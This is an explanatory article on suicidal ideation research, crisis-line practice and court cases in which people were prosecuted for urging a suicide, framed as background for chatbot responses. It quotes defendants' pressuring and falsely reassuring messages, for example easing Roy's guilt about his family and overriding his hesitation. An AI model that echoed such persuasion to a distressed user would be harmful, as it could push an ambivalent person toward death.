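# Suicide encouragement cases, crisis-line research and how AI models should respond

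## Suicidal thoughts, crisis lines and chatbots: the background

Some people tell chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that they wish they were dead. The chatbot might express sympathy, ask a question, give the number of a crisis line, agree that things sound hopeless, or decline to continue. The developer has to decide in advance which of these responses the training should favour, both for a 15-year-old who has had a bad evening and for an adult who intends to attempt suicide that night.

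Suicide is the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI. By some estimates, more than half of people with a mental health condition never seek treatment. Chatbots are cheap and available at any hour, and up to one in eight American adolescents have turned to them for mental health support.

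People were responding to suicidal statements long before chatbots existed, sometimes well and sometimes badly. Prosecutors have charged some people who urged another person to die, and researchers have listened to crisis calls and followed up with the callers. The criminal cases and the research are both relevant to what a model should say, but understanding them requires some vocabulary and a basic idea of how suicidal thinking works.

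### From a wish to be dead to an intention to act

Clinicians call thoughts of suicide *suicidal ideation*. Ideation is passive when a person wishes to be dead, and active when they think of killing themselves. *Suicidal intent* means that the person has some intention to act on these thoughts, with or without a specific plan. "I wish I were dead" literally expresses passive ideation, but the person who says it may have a suicide plan, or may be exhausted and have no thought of dying.

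A filter that reacts only to the word "suicide" would treat people in very different situations alike. For *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, Van Wyk and Gibson (2022) took the 200 most recent conversations containing the word from Youthline, a New Zealand service that counsels 12- to 24-year-olds by text message. In 42 of them the young person was distressed but not currently suicidal, in 17 the texter was worried about somebody else, and in ten the researchers could not tell whether the texter was suicidal, because the counsellor had not asked. Excluding these, along with duplicates and one texter who was not a young person, left 125 conversations. In about half of those, the young person had thought about how they would end their life. In the other half, they had suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent. One texter in this second group wrote: "Passively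 wanting to die and being actively suicidal are different things."

The best-known instrument for telling them apart is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS. Three American universities developed it for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression, and in 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration declared it the standard for measuring suicidal ideation and behaviour in clinical trials, according to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*. The questions are plain enough that a person with no mental health training can ask them. The scale has five grades of ideation:

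| Grade | What the person reports | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Passive ideation |
| 2 | General thoughts of ending their life | Active ideation |
| 3 | Thoughts about how they might do it, with no intention to act | Active ideation |
| 4 | Some intention to act, without a specific plan | Intent |
| 5 | Intention to act, with a specific plan | Intent |

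On the full form, which a Californian county publishes as *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent*, the interviewer starts with the first two of the five questions. If the person says no to both, the interviewer goes straight to questions about past behaviour. If the person says yes to the second, the interviewer asks the other three. The shortest versions take two to six questions.

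*The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) reports on three groups: 124 adolescents who had attempted suicide, 312 depressed adolescents in a drug trial and 237 adults who came to an emergency department for psychiatric reasons. People who began in the upper grades, 4 or 5, had higher odds of attempting suicide during the study. This supports asking about intent, but the study measured attempts, which are far more common than deaths, so it doesn't show that the scale can identify who will die.

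A grade also describes only one moment, and suicidal thoughts can change within hours. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) used smartphone prompts to follow 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the previous year and 36 psychiatric inpatients. Several times a day, participants rated how strongly they wanted to die, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed by at least a standard deviation from the one a few hours earlier. Hopelessness, loneliness and the sense of being a burden varied with the suicidal thoughts but did little to predict how those thoughts would change next.

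*Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, which followed 51 German inpatients aged 12 to 18, found the same instability in suicidal thoughts, as did *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 real-time studies. Many of these participants were already in serious distress, so the swings may well be smaller among the wider group of people who mention suicide to a chatbot.

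Most conversations are much shorter than a few hours, and the evidence that a person's state changes within a single one is thinner, mostly transcripts and clinical experience. One Youthline texter described violent thoughts and, when the counsellor asked about them, said they had gone back to being murmurs. Saltz and Leibowicz state that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within one conversation. If that is right, an answer someone gives at the start of a long chat may be out of date by the end.

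Many suicidal people want both to die and to live. Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, define suicidal ambivalence as having reasons to die and reasons to live (or at least not to die) at the same time. They cite a survey in which 94% of suicidal people said they had at some time debated with themselves whether to live. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites a sample of 888 people who had attempted suicide, 85.4% of whom had been ambivalent about dying. Often the only outward sign is a "maybe" or a "not yet". Teismann and colleagues acknowledge that good research on ambivalence is scarce, and most of what exists comes from people who survived an attempt, who may differ from those who died. Still, if most suicidal people are undecided, a listener can strengthen their reasons to live or their reasons to die, which is the main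 reason to think the wording of a reply matters.

### What crisis lines and gatekeepers do

The largest American crisis service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The US Government Accountability Office's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes it as a network of independent centres that answer calls, texts and chats. It replaced a ten-digit number in July 2022. It has since received more than 23 million contacts, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026).

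The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, whatever the caller says the call is about. The accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, supplies two questions: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors may change the wording but not the substance. They should ask within roughly the first five minutes of a call, or the first five to seven messages of a text exchange, because an attempt may already be under way.

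If the person says yes when asked about suicidal thoughts, the counsellor does a fuller safety assessment. This covers the person's desire to die, their intent, their capability of acting, and the "buffers" that hold them back. The counsellor learns much of this by listening to the person's own account, then fills the gaps with questions, so the conversation doesn't become a questionnaire. Together they make a safety plan covering the warning signs of a crisis, ways to cope, people and professionals to contact, and how to make the person's environment safer. The counsellor closes by offering follow-up where the person needs it. Giving out a phone number is a referral, which does much less than this process, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that "call 988" does not amount to a safety plan.

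Crisis lines rarely send emergency services. The rules allow it without the person's agreement only when the person is at imminent risk and cannot or will not act for their own safety, or when an attempt is in progress. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, added up reports from participating centres for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and found that the centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of nearly two million calls. On the far fewer calls where counsellors judged the risk to be imminent, centres sent them with the person's agreement 25.3% of the time and without it 24.8% of the time. Involuntary dispatch therefore happened on fewer than 1% of all calls.

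Individual centres can differ widely from these averages. In an older sample of four centres, the dispatch rate ranged from 0.5% of calls at one to 8.5% at another, and centres still record such cases differently. The public also fears dispatch more than the rate warrants. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police. Fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold keeps some people from calling a helpline.

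Samaritans, the volunteer service for the UK and Ireland, puts more weight on listening. Volunteers ask questions and help callers explore their feelings, but don't give advice or make decisions for them. Samaritans keeps most conversations confidential, but it may call an ambulance for a caller it can identify if, for example, the caller loses consciousness or cannot understand the risks. Two established services agree on listening without judgement but differ on how far the listener should steer, so there is no single human benchmark for chatbots.

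Most suicidal people will never reach either service, which is the argument for training everybody else. Gatekeeper training teaches lay people (teachers, colleagues, relatives) to notice someone at risk and connect them with help. In one widely known version, Question, Persuade, Refer, the gatekeeper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, then tries to persuade them to accept help, and finally refers them to somebody who can provide it. Its advocates compare it to CPR, which a bystander performs until a professional takes over. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested thinking of chatbots as gatekeepers. The comparison is useful but limited, because a human gatekeeper can stay in the room or make the phone call.

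### Why nobody can predict individual suicides well

Neither a model nor a clinician can reliably work out which users are in real danger and save the careful reply for them. Researchers pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Of those who died, 41% had expressed suicidal ideation when assessed earlier (the sensitivity), and outside psychiatric settings only 22% had. Of those who did not die by suicide, 14% had also expressed it (a specificity of 86%).

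If 100 people in a group of 100,000 die by suicide over the following years, the pooled rates imply that 41 of them would have spoken of suicidal thoughts beforehand. So would about 14,000 of the other 99,900. Because suicide is so rare, predicting it for everyone who spoke of such thoughts would be wrong more than 99% of the time. It would also miss 59 of the 100 deaths.

The cohort studies in the same meta-analysis had similar results. Over an average of about nine years, 1.7% of people who had expressed suicidal ideation died by suicide. The figure was 3.9% in psychiatric groups and 0.3% in other groups. Results varied enormously between studies, so none of these numbers is precise. Suicide plans were more strongly associated with suicide than ideation in general. The odds of suicide were 8.5 times higher for plans, compared with 3.2 times higher where studies did not specify the kind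 of thought, though the estimate for plans comes from four studies.

This may not apply to a live conversation, because most of the studies assessed people once and then followed up years later. Suicidal thoughts can change within hours, so they could predict the next day better than the next decade. But that instability also makes short-term forecasting hard, and some attempts give almost no warning. In studies that Teismann and colleagues cite, up to 48% of people who had attempted suicide acted less than ten minutes after deciding to.

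Somebody who mentions suicide is still telling the listener about serious distress, and an attempt in progress calls for urgent action whatever the statistics. A reply has to be decent for the many people who will live as well as for the few who might not. A user who denies suicidal thoughts may still be at risk.

### What courts, outcome studies and chatbot tests can answer

A criminal court decides whether one person is to blame for one death. It can examine the words message by message, as the Massachusetts courts did in *Commonwealth v. Carter*, where a young woman was convicted of manslaughter over what she said to her boyfriend. But a court doesn't need to establish how often such words end in a death, and judges seldom see conversations in which somebody said the same things and nobody died.

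Outcome research is about what helps people on average. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that between July 2022 and December 2024, suicide deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 were 11% (4,372 deaths) below the level that earlier trends predicted, and the fall was larger in the ten states where calls to 988 had grown most. This is encouraging evidence for the service as a whole, but it doesn't rule out other causes or show which part of a call helped. Controlled trials and studies of individual calls provide better evidence about what helps within a call, but they usually measure distress or suicidal thoughts because there are too few deaths to analyse. Crisis centres mostly don't know what happened to their callers.

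In a scripted chatbot test, researchers or a program play the user and score the replies. They can send the same messages to ten models in an afternoon and see exactly how each one responds. They rarely learn how the replies would affect a user, because no real user takes part. The score measures how closely a reply matches someone's idea of a good one, and how far to trust that idea depends largely on the outcome research. Lawsuits and published chat logs involve real users, but they come to light because something went wrong, and the lawsuits contain allegations that a court may not yet have tested.

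Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans free at any hour on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. People in other countries can look up a local service on Find A Helpline, an international directory.

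## Commonwealth v. Carter: a manslaughter conviction for words

Conrad Roy died by suicide in Fairhaven, Massachusetts, on 12 July 2014, aged 18. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17 and at home in another town. In 2017 a judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter because of what she had said to Roy over the phone and what she then failed to do. The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, had allowed the prosecution to go ahead in 2016, and it upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019). Both judgments quote Carter's messages at length and show which parts of what she said the judges thought criminal.

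### From urging treatment to urging suicide

The two met while visiting relatives in Florida, in 2011 according to the first judgment and 2012 according to the second. They rarely saw each other afterwards and kept up the relationship by text and phone. Roy had been receiving treatment for mental health problems since 2011, and he and Carter often discussed his suicidal thoughts. Between October 2012 and July 2014 he attempted suicide several times, but each time he either stopped or sought rescue.

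At first Carter did roughly what gatekeeper training teaches. She urged Roy to get professional help. In early June 2014, when she was about to enter a psychiatric hospital for an eating disorder, she asked him to come too so they could support each other. He refused. She later told a friend that Roy had said that nothing the staff did would change how he felt, and that she had started giving up because nothing she did was helping.

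By the end of June Carter was pressing Roy to die. Some of her messages assisted him in planning how, where and when. Many more encouraged him, usually when he hesitated. Roy wrote that another day wouldn't hurt, and Carter told him he couldn't keep putting it off. He worried that his death would leave his parents and sisters depressed. She answered that they would be sad for a while, accept it and move on, and that she would take care of them. When he said he was panicking again, she told him the time was right and he should stop thinking about it. On the last morning he said he was going back to sleep, and she replied that if he didn't act now he never would.

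Carter also accused Roy of making excuses, got him to make a promise and told him he couldn't break it. In one message she threatened him with treatment: "You just need to do it Conrad or I'm gonna get you help". Roy was ambivalent and kept giving reasons to live, or at least to wait, but Carter kept arguing against them.

Her motive is less clear. Two days before Roy's death, Carter told two friends that he was missing, although she was still in contact with him. Prosecutors called this a dry run and argued that she wanted her friends' attention and was afraid of looking like a liar if he lived. In a message two months later, Carter explained that she couldn't let him go on living as he was. The court didn't have to decide her motive, because manslaughter doesn't depend on it.

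On the evening of 12 July, during the fatal attempt, Roy and Carter spoke twice by phone, for more than 40 minutes each time. He made the first call and she made the second. Nobody recorded either call. Soon afterwards she texted a friend that he had stopped answering her and that she thought he had killed himself. More than two hours after the second call, she texted Roy's sister to ask where he was, without saying what she knew. On 15 September she wrote to the same friend that the death was her fault. She said Roy had got out of his truck because he was scared and she had told him to get back in.

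### How words can amount to manslaughter

Massachusetts had no statute against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter. This is a common-law crime in the state: judges have defined it through their decisions, and the legislature has set only the punishment. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant intentionally engaged in wanton or reckless conduct that caused the death, but it doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant the victim to die.

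Conduct is wanton or reckless if it creates a high likelihood of substantial harm to another person. Carelessness is not enough. The prosecution can prove recklessness by showing either that the defendant knew of the grave danger and chose to run the risk, or that an ordinary person in the same circumstances would have recognised the danger. The judges thought this part of the case was easy because Carter knew about Roy's illness, his earlier attempts and his plans, and she went on pressing him.

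Causation was much harder, and in its 2019 judgment the court called it an "incredibly complex inquiry" in cases of suicide. A person's free and independent act of suicide ordinarily breaks the legal link between the death and anything someone else said earlier. Carter's lawyers argued in 2016 that suicide must always break that link, because words can never overcome a person's will to live.

The court disagreed. It reasoned that if a speaker's words overpower a vulnerable person's will, what that person does next is no longer independent, and the law can treat the speaker as its cause. Whether this happened depends on the circumstances. In Carter's case the judges pointed to her constant pressure, Roy's fragile mental state, her "virtual" presence by phone during the attempt, and evidence that she knew she had some control over what he did.

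There was some precedent for holding one person responsible for another's self-inflicted death. In a 1961 case, a man taunted his wife and gave her practical help when she threatened suicide after two earlier attempts. The court said a jury could have convicted him of manslaughter. In 1963 it upheld the convictions of two men who had joined a third in a potentially deadly game that killed him. But those defendants were physically present and did more than talk. The court acknowledged in 2016 that it had never considered a manslaughter indictment based on words alone.

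A court has to infer whether words overpowered a person's will, because nobody can observe it. The evidence is what the person was doing before the words, what the speaker said, and what the person did next, so the sequence of events on 12 July mattered a great deal.

### What the trial judge relied on

Carter waived her right to a jury, so Judge Lawrence Moniz of the Juvenile Court decided the case. His June 2017 verdict divided the evidence by time. He found that Carter's conduct from 30 June to 12 July, the period of the text messages, was wanton and reckless, but that the prosecution had not proved it caused Roy's death. Roy had done extensive research, made the preparations, chosen the place and begun the attempt himself. Moniz called this a chain of "self-causation".

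Roy interrupted his suicide attempt when he got out of the truck. Moniz thought this was entirely consistent with the earlier attempts, when Roy had also turned back. He found that Carter then told Roy to get back in, knowing the danger and his fears and doubts, and that Roy obeyed. He treated her conduct from that point as a cause of the death.

After giving the instruction, Carter never told Roy to get out. She knew where he was, and the town's police and fire departments were about half a mile from him, but she didn't call the police. She also didn't call his mother or sister, though he had given her their phone numbers a few days earlier at her request. Moniz found that the instruction and the failure to act were both reckless and that they caused Roy's death.

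Carter gave the decisive instruction in an unrecorded phone call, although the press called this the texting suicide case. The earlier messages still mattered as evidence because they established what she knew about Roy when she gave that instruction. But it seems to follow from Moniz's reasoning that if Roy had never left the truck, the same two weeks of messages would not have made her guilty of manslaughter.

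Moniz also gave no weight to the possibility that Roy would have died by suicide later. He cited an 1816 Massachusetts case in which prosecutors charged a prisoner with urging the man in the next cell to kill himself, hours before the man's scheduled execution. The jury acquitted, but the court had instructed it that persuading someone to die by suicide could be homicide, however little time the person had left.

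In August 2017 Moniz sentenced Carter to two and a half years in jail, of which she had to serve 15 months, and five years of probation, according to MPR News' *Woman who sent texts urging suicide gets 15 months in jail* (2017). He let her stay free until her appeals in the Massachusetts courts ended.

### The free-speech question

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much offensive and even harmful speech, and Carter's lawyers argued that it protected hers. The court rejected this argument for two reasons.

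The Massachusetts court's main reason for rejecting Carter's free-speech argument was that manslaughter law forbids recklessly causing a death and doesn't single out speech. People commit many crimes by speaking, such as making threats, and they can't escape liability just because they used words. The US Supreme Court calls such speech "speech integral to criminal conduct" and has long treated it as unprotected. The Massachusetts judges said they were punishing "reckless or wanton words causing death", not words alone.

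As a fallback, the court said the conviction would survive even strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction on the content of speech to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn. Preserving life is a compelling interest, and the court said the law is narrow because it reaches only pressure that overpowers a person's will to live. People remain free to discuss suicide and euthanasia in general, and to defend them.

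In their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* to the US Supreme Court, Carter's lawyers (Marx, Fick and colleagues, 2019) argued that the Massachusetts judges had misread the precedent they relied on, the 1949 labour case *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* The union members in that case had picketed and patrolled as well as spoken, so their speech was part of a larger unlawful course of conduct. Carter had only spoken, and if her speech was the whole crime, it made little sense to call it integral to some other criminal conduct. The Minnesota Supreme Court had rejected the same use of *Giboney* in *Melchert-Dinkel*, a 2014 case about encouraging suicide online, and courts in Illinois and North Carolina had rejected it in stalking cases.

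This is a serious criticism of the court's main reason, since almost any law against harmful speech could be upheld if the speech itself counted as the criminal conduct. The court's fallback reason is stronger because it states a limit, but that limit depends on the idea of an overpowered will, which is hard to define in advance.

### The other objections

The most intuitive objection is that Roy caused his own death. In its petition, the defence stressed that he acted alone, that he had attempted suicide before without Carter's involvement, and that he had struggled for years with problems unrelated to her. According to the defence, undisputed expert evidence at the trial identified earlier attempts as the strongest predictor of suicide. The court agreed with Moniz that Roy was the cause of his own actions until he got out of the truck, but it refused to extend this to his return. By then,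 it said, he had saved himself again, and the person he trusted most had badgered him into going back.

Moniz never explicitly said that Carter had coerced Roy or overpowered his will. The appeal judges read this into his verdict. They presumed that he knew the law and said his finding of causation at that precise moment included the idea of coercion. This is one of the weaker steps in the judgment, because the unstated finding is what separates criminal pressure from mere encouragement.

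The *Michelle Carter Appeal Brief* also argued, more narrowly, that no evidence showed that Roy would have lived if Carter had called for help. The 2019 judgment doesn't settle what a call would have achieved. In discussing her failure to act, the court stressed that the conviction also rested on her instruction.

Everything known about the instruction comes from Carter's message to her friend two months later. The defence called this message rambling and uncorroborated, and pointed out that the prosecution itself had portrayed Carter as an attention-seeking liar. The court replied that Massachusetts law doesn't require separate proof of every detail in a confession. It requires some evidence that the crime was real, and in a homicide case the death itself can be enough. Here the evidence also included phone records, weeks of messages urging suicide, and photographs of the scene that fitted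 Carter's description of what she had heard.

That reply meets the legal rule but doesn't remove the doubt. The records show that the two were on the phone, and the photographs make it more likely that Carter was describing a real call. Neither shows that she told Roy to get back in, and no court could read or hear those words, which matter most in the case. A judge could still reasonably believe her, since she was admitting to something terrible and the admission matched her earlier messages.

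The next objection was that the law was too vague. A criminal law has to give people fair warning of what it forbids and give police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. On fair warning, the court pointed to its older cases and to Carter's own behaviour. She had asked Roy to delete their messages, deleted some herself, lied to the police and told her friend that she could go to jail. Marx and colleagues replied that this left the second requirement unanswered, because it didn't establish how coercive words have to be or how many messages make somebody "virtually present". The court had said in 2016 that it could not define where on the spectrum between speech and physical acts manslaughter begins, and that judges would have to decide case by case. This approach suits unusual facts but gives people little guidance beforehand about where the line is.

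The defence also wanted the court to consider Carter's age, by asking what a reasonable juvenile would have understood. The judges said they didn't need to decide whether that was the right standard, because Moniz had found that Carter herself knew the danger. He had considered her age when sentencing her. She was a month short of 18, her maturity was normal for her age, and her conduct over several days had not been impulsive.

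The broadest objection is that if words can be manslaughter, a relative who talks with a terminally ill person about ending their life might fear prosecution. In 2016 the court said that the case was not about someone offering "support, comfort, and even assistance" to a mature adult with a terminal illness. In 2019 it gave the same assurance about end-of-life discussions with a doctor, relative or friend. Marx and colleagues replied that the court had good intentions but had given no rule to support them. It is unclear whether the assurance would apply if the illness were not terminal or the suffering were mental, and a prosecutor who thought all suicide wrong could still bring charges.

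They turned out to be partly right. In *Roger M. Kligler & another vs. Attorney General & another* (2022), the same court said that its 2016 remark about assistance was not binding, and that manslaughter law can apply to a doctor who assists a terminally ill patient's suicide, even out of compassion. But a lower court in the same case had ruled that doctors may give advice and information about assisted suicide, and the state didn't appeal that ruling. An honest conversation with a dying adult therefore looks fairly safe in Massachusetts, though practical help does not.

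The US Supreme Court never ruled on these arguments. Massachusetts at first waived its right to respond to Carter's petition, but the Court requested a response and then denied the petition on 13 January 2020, according to the docket, *Michelle Carter, Petitioner v. Massachusetts* (2019). Courthouse News reported that the Court gave no explanation, as is usual. A denial leaves the conviction standing without endorsing the reasoning, so the Massachusetts judgments bind courts only in that state. Carter had begun her sentence in February 2019, and the sheriff's department expected to release her on 23 January 2020, according to CBS News' *U.S. Supreme Court Declines To Hear Appeal Of Michelle Carter Texting Suicide Case*.

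### What was wrongful in the conversation

The court limited its ruling to pressure, but the pressure it described was not always harsh. Carter called Roy "babe" and promised to look after his family. The 2016 judgment cites the way she eased his guilt about leaving them, along with her frustration at his delays and her threat to seek treatment for him, as evidence that she understood his fragility and took advantage of it. Reassurance can therefore be a form of pressure when it removes something that was holding a person back.

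Carter was more culpable because she knew how vulnerable Roy was. He had told her about his illness, his previous attempts and his fears, and she was his closest confidant, perhaps his only one. A stranger who said the same things without knowing this would have been less obviously reckless and would probably have had less influence.

Carter's instruction to get back in was decisive for causation. The 2016 court observed that once Roy got out, he might have put off his death, attempted suicide later or perhaps sought treatment. Carter's instruction closed off those possibilities when he had just acted on his wish to live. She seems to have recognized this herself. In the September message, she wrote that she could have stopped him by saying she loved him and telling him not to do it, though nobody can know whether she was right.

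Moniz found that Carter's failure to summon help was wrongful because she had told Roy to get back in. He relied on *Commonwealth v. Levesque*, a 2002 case, for the rule that a person whose actions create a life-threatening risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it. In that case, a homeless couple escaped a fire in the building where they were living and didn't report it, and six firefighters died, as Catholic News Agency's *texting suicide case could impact assisted suicide legislation* recounts. Moniz did not say that Carter would have had a duty simply because she was Roy's girlfriend or because she was listening.

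## Other prosecutions and the laws against encouraging suicide

Massachusetts had no law about encouraging suicide, so its courts applied the existing crime of manslaughter to Michelle Carter's words. Many other places have a specific law, but those laws differ on whether encouragement is a crime and whether someone has to die before it becomes one. What the defendants said also varied widely, from cruel to apparently kind.

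### A stranger who pretended to share the plan

William Melchert-Dinkel was a nurse in Faribault, Minnesota. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) describes how he posed online as a suicidal young female nurse. He answered posts on suicide websites by Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old from Coventry, England, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Ottawa, Canada. He won their trust by feigning sympathy and falsely told both that he was going to die by suicide too.

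Drybrough had been physically and mentally ill for years. In July 2005 Melchert-Dinkel gave him step-by-step instructions for one method, and recommended it again when Drybrough asked about another. In his last message, four days before he died, Drybrough said that he got scared and kept hoping things might change, and he apologised: "If you want someone who's suicidal, I'm just not there yet."

Kajouji already had a plan when Melchert-Dinkel wrote to her in March 2008. He approved of her decision to die and argued only about how she should do it. He said he wished they could both die that night, and promised to follow her shortly. She told him it was a big relief to talk to someone. When she said she had felt much better since making her decision, he replied "great". She died three days after their first conversation.

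Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide, with up to 15 years in prison. The trial judge found that Melchert-Dinkel had advised and encouraged both deaths. On appeal the state argued that the First Amendment didn't protect what he said, and the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected each of its arguments:

- The state called his words speech integral to criminal conduct, the exception that Massachusetts later used against Carter. But suicide was not a crime in Minnesota, Britain or Canada, so his words were not part of anybody's crime. The state also called them integral to the crime of assisting suicide, which the court thought circular, because the statute didn't require any physical help and the speech itself was the offence.
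- Incitement means urging imminent *lawless* action, and suicide is lawful.
- Fraud requires some material gain. Melchert-Dinkel lied, but the court couldn't see what he gained in that sense.

The law could still survive if it was narrowly drawn to protect life, and the court considered assisting, advising and encouraging separately. Assisting means providing someone with what they need for a purpose, which can include spoken or written instructions about methods. The court kept the ban on assisting because of this meaning and because the statute covered only speech aimed at a particular individual. It struck out the bans on advising and encouraging. In their ordinary meanings, advising is informing people, and encouraging is giving them courage, confidence or hope. Neither needs a direct causal connection to a death, and both could cover a conversation in which one person simply defends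 suicide.

The Minnesota ruling is in tension with the Massachusetts judgment that upheld Carter's conviction five years later. The two courts disagree about what counts as speech integral to a crime, but they disagree less about what a state may punish. Massachusetts had to prove that Carter's words caused the death, while Minnesota's ban on encouragement didn't require proof of causation. A Minnesota law limited to coercive words that cause a death might have survived, though the court had no reason to consider one.

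Justice Alan Page dissented in part. He agreed with striking the two words, but thought that assisting somebody takes a concrete act, such as supplying materials. If instructions count, he argued, "assists" covers everything "advises" did, and a book that describes suicides could be criminal. The majority replied that the law covers only speech aimed at one individual. That answers his concern about books but not the overlap between "assists" and "advises", since instructing someone is one way of informing them.

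The case went back to the trial judge, who convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. In *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld only the Drybrough conviction. The defence had pointed out that somebody else had also given Drybrough instructions, and that he died several days after the last message. The court answered that the help need not be the only cause of the death or come immediately before it.

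The court accepted that Melchert-Dinkel had also intended to help Kajouji die, but he had given her some practical advice and no detailed instructions. Prosecutors said he had provided "a confidant, a suicide partner, strength, knowledge". The judges considered all of this encouragement, advice and general comfort, which the law no longer covered, and cited the "overall tone of comfort and support" as a reason to reverse the conviction.

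So his liability depended on how detailed his instructions were. The conversation with Kajouji is probably the more instructive of the two for somebody designing a chatbot. It was warm, she found it a relief, and it was not a crime in Minnesota, but he did nothing that a crisis counsellor would do to help her stay alive.

Melchert-Dinkel served almost six months in jail, according to KROC News' *State Appeals Court To Reconsider Assisted Suicide Case*. Under the narrowed law, a jury convicted an organisation, Final Exit Network, of assisting a suicide. In 2016, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and again found the ban on assistance constitutional.

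### Abuse and commands from a girlfriend

Inyoung You and her boyfriend, Alexander Urtula, were students at Boston College. Urtula died by suicide at 22, on 20 May 2019, the day he was due to graduate. The Suffolk County District Attorney's Office's *Young Woman Pleads Guilty to Manslaughter for her Role in Boyfriend’s Suicide* (2021) gives the prosecution's account. Between 29 March and his death, she sent him 47,130 text messages, about 900 a day, repeatedly telling him that he should kill himself or die. She also abused him physically and psychologically during their 18-month relationship. On the morning he died, she was tracking his phone, and she was present at his death.

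Prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter, the same charge Carter had faced, and closely followed the language of the Carter judgments in saying that the abuse had "stripped the victim of his free will". They also said that Urtula became suicidal only because of the abuse, citing his medical records, his journal and the testimony of friends and family. This answered the argument that Carter's lawyers had made about Roy's earlier attempts.

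In January 2021 Judge Christine Roach refused to dismiss the charge based on what Inyoung You had said, finding that her words could have caused Urtula's death, according to Boston 25 News' *Woman charged in suicide death of Boston College student pleads guilty*. Inyoung You pleaded guilty that December. She received a suspended jail sentence of two and a half years and ten years of probation (WBUR, 2021). The prosecution and defence jointly recommended the sentence after prosecutors consulted Urtula's family.

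You admitted in court that her abuse had directly contributed to the death. But because she pleaded guilty, no jury heard the evidence or decided whether Urtula would have lived without the abuse. The case also provides little evidence about the effect of the commands alone, because they came with physical violence and tens of thousands of other messages.

### A husband who stood to gain

Most of the statements Graham Morant was accused of making to his wife were arguments for suicide. Jennifer Morant, who lived in Queensland, Australia, had chronic back pain, depression and anxiety, according to Deakin University (2018). She died by suicide in November 2014, aged 56. Her husband was the only beneficiary of her three life insurance policies, worth 1.4 million Australian dollars.

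Prosecutors in *R v Morant* (2018), a Supreme Court of Queensland case, alleged that Morant praised someone who had died by suicide and left insurance money to a partner, and suggested that his wife do the same. They alleged that he told her it would not be a sin, and that she wasn't strong enough to survive the "raptures", which he said were imminent. He allegedly explained what he would do with the money and agreed to give some of it to people she had listed. They also alleged that he let her visit friends on the condition that she end her life when she returned.

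Several of these arguments addressed concerns that might have held her back, such as her faith and the effect on other people. Carter's promise to look after Roy's family similarly addressed a concern that might have held him back. However, the court had no recording of the Morants' conversations. The evidence came from people Jennifer Morant had told about them, so the jury could judge the gist of what her husband said better than his exact words.

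Queensland has three separate offences: procuring a suicide, counselling (urging or advising) a person to kill themselves and thereby inducing them to do it, and aiding a suicide. Each carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Justice Peter Davis explained that counselling is meant to make somebody form the intention to die, while aiding is meant to help somebody carry out that intention.

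For counselling, the jury had to be sure that Morant intended to persuade his wife to die, and that she would not have killed herself but for what he said. Davis thought it would be too easy on the prosecution to require only that his words were a "substantial or significant cause" of her decision, because people who decide to die may have many reasons. The "but for" test is demanding because the jury must decide what a woman with a long history of illness and suicidal thoughts would have done if her husband had talked to her differently, which nobody can observe.

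The aiding charge concerned Morant going with his wife to buy equipment the day before she died. The prosecution had to prove that he knew she would or might use it to kill herself and that he intended to help, but not that she would have lived without his help. Morant told police that she had talked of suicide for years and never acted. The appeal judges held that the likelihood of her death didn't matter if he meant to help her kill herself.

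The jury convicted Morant of both offences. Davis sentenced him to ten years in prison for the counselling and six years, served at the same time, for the aiding. The Independent reported that Davis rejected Morant's claim to have acted out of compassion, and believed the ruling was the first of its kind anywhere. In 2020 the Court of Appeal dismissed Morant's appeals, and its president called the case "a paradigm case that exhibits the wickedness of the offence", according to the summary in Queensland Judgments.

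Queensland also treats causation differently from Massachusetts. Davis said that a voluntary suicide breaks the causal chain between another person's conduct and the death, so someone who talks a person into suicide has not killed them. The separate offence exists to cover that case.

### English law: no death required

In England and Wales, prosecutors don't have to prove that the encouragement caused a suicide. Under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, a person commits a crime by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a suicide or attempted suicide, intending to encourage or assist one. This is a crime even if nobody then attempts suicide. The defendant doesn't need to have a particular person in mind, so a post addressed to strangers could qualify. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

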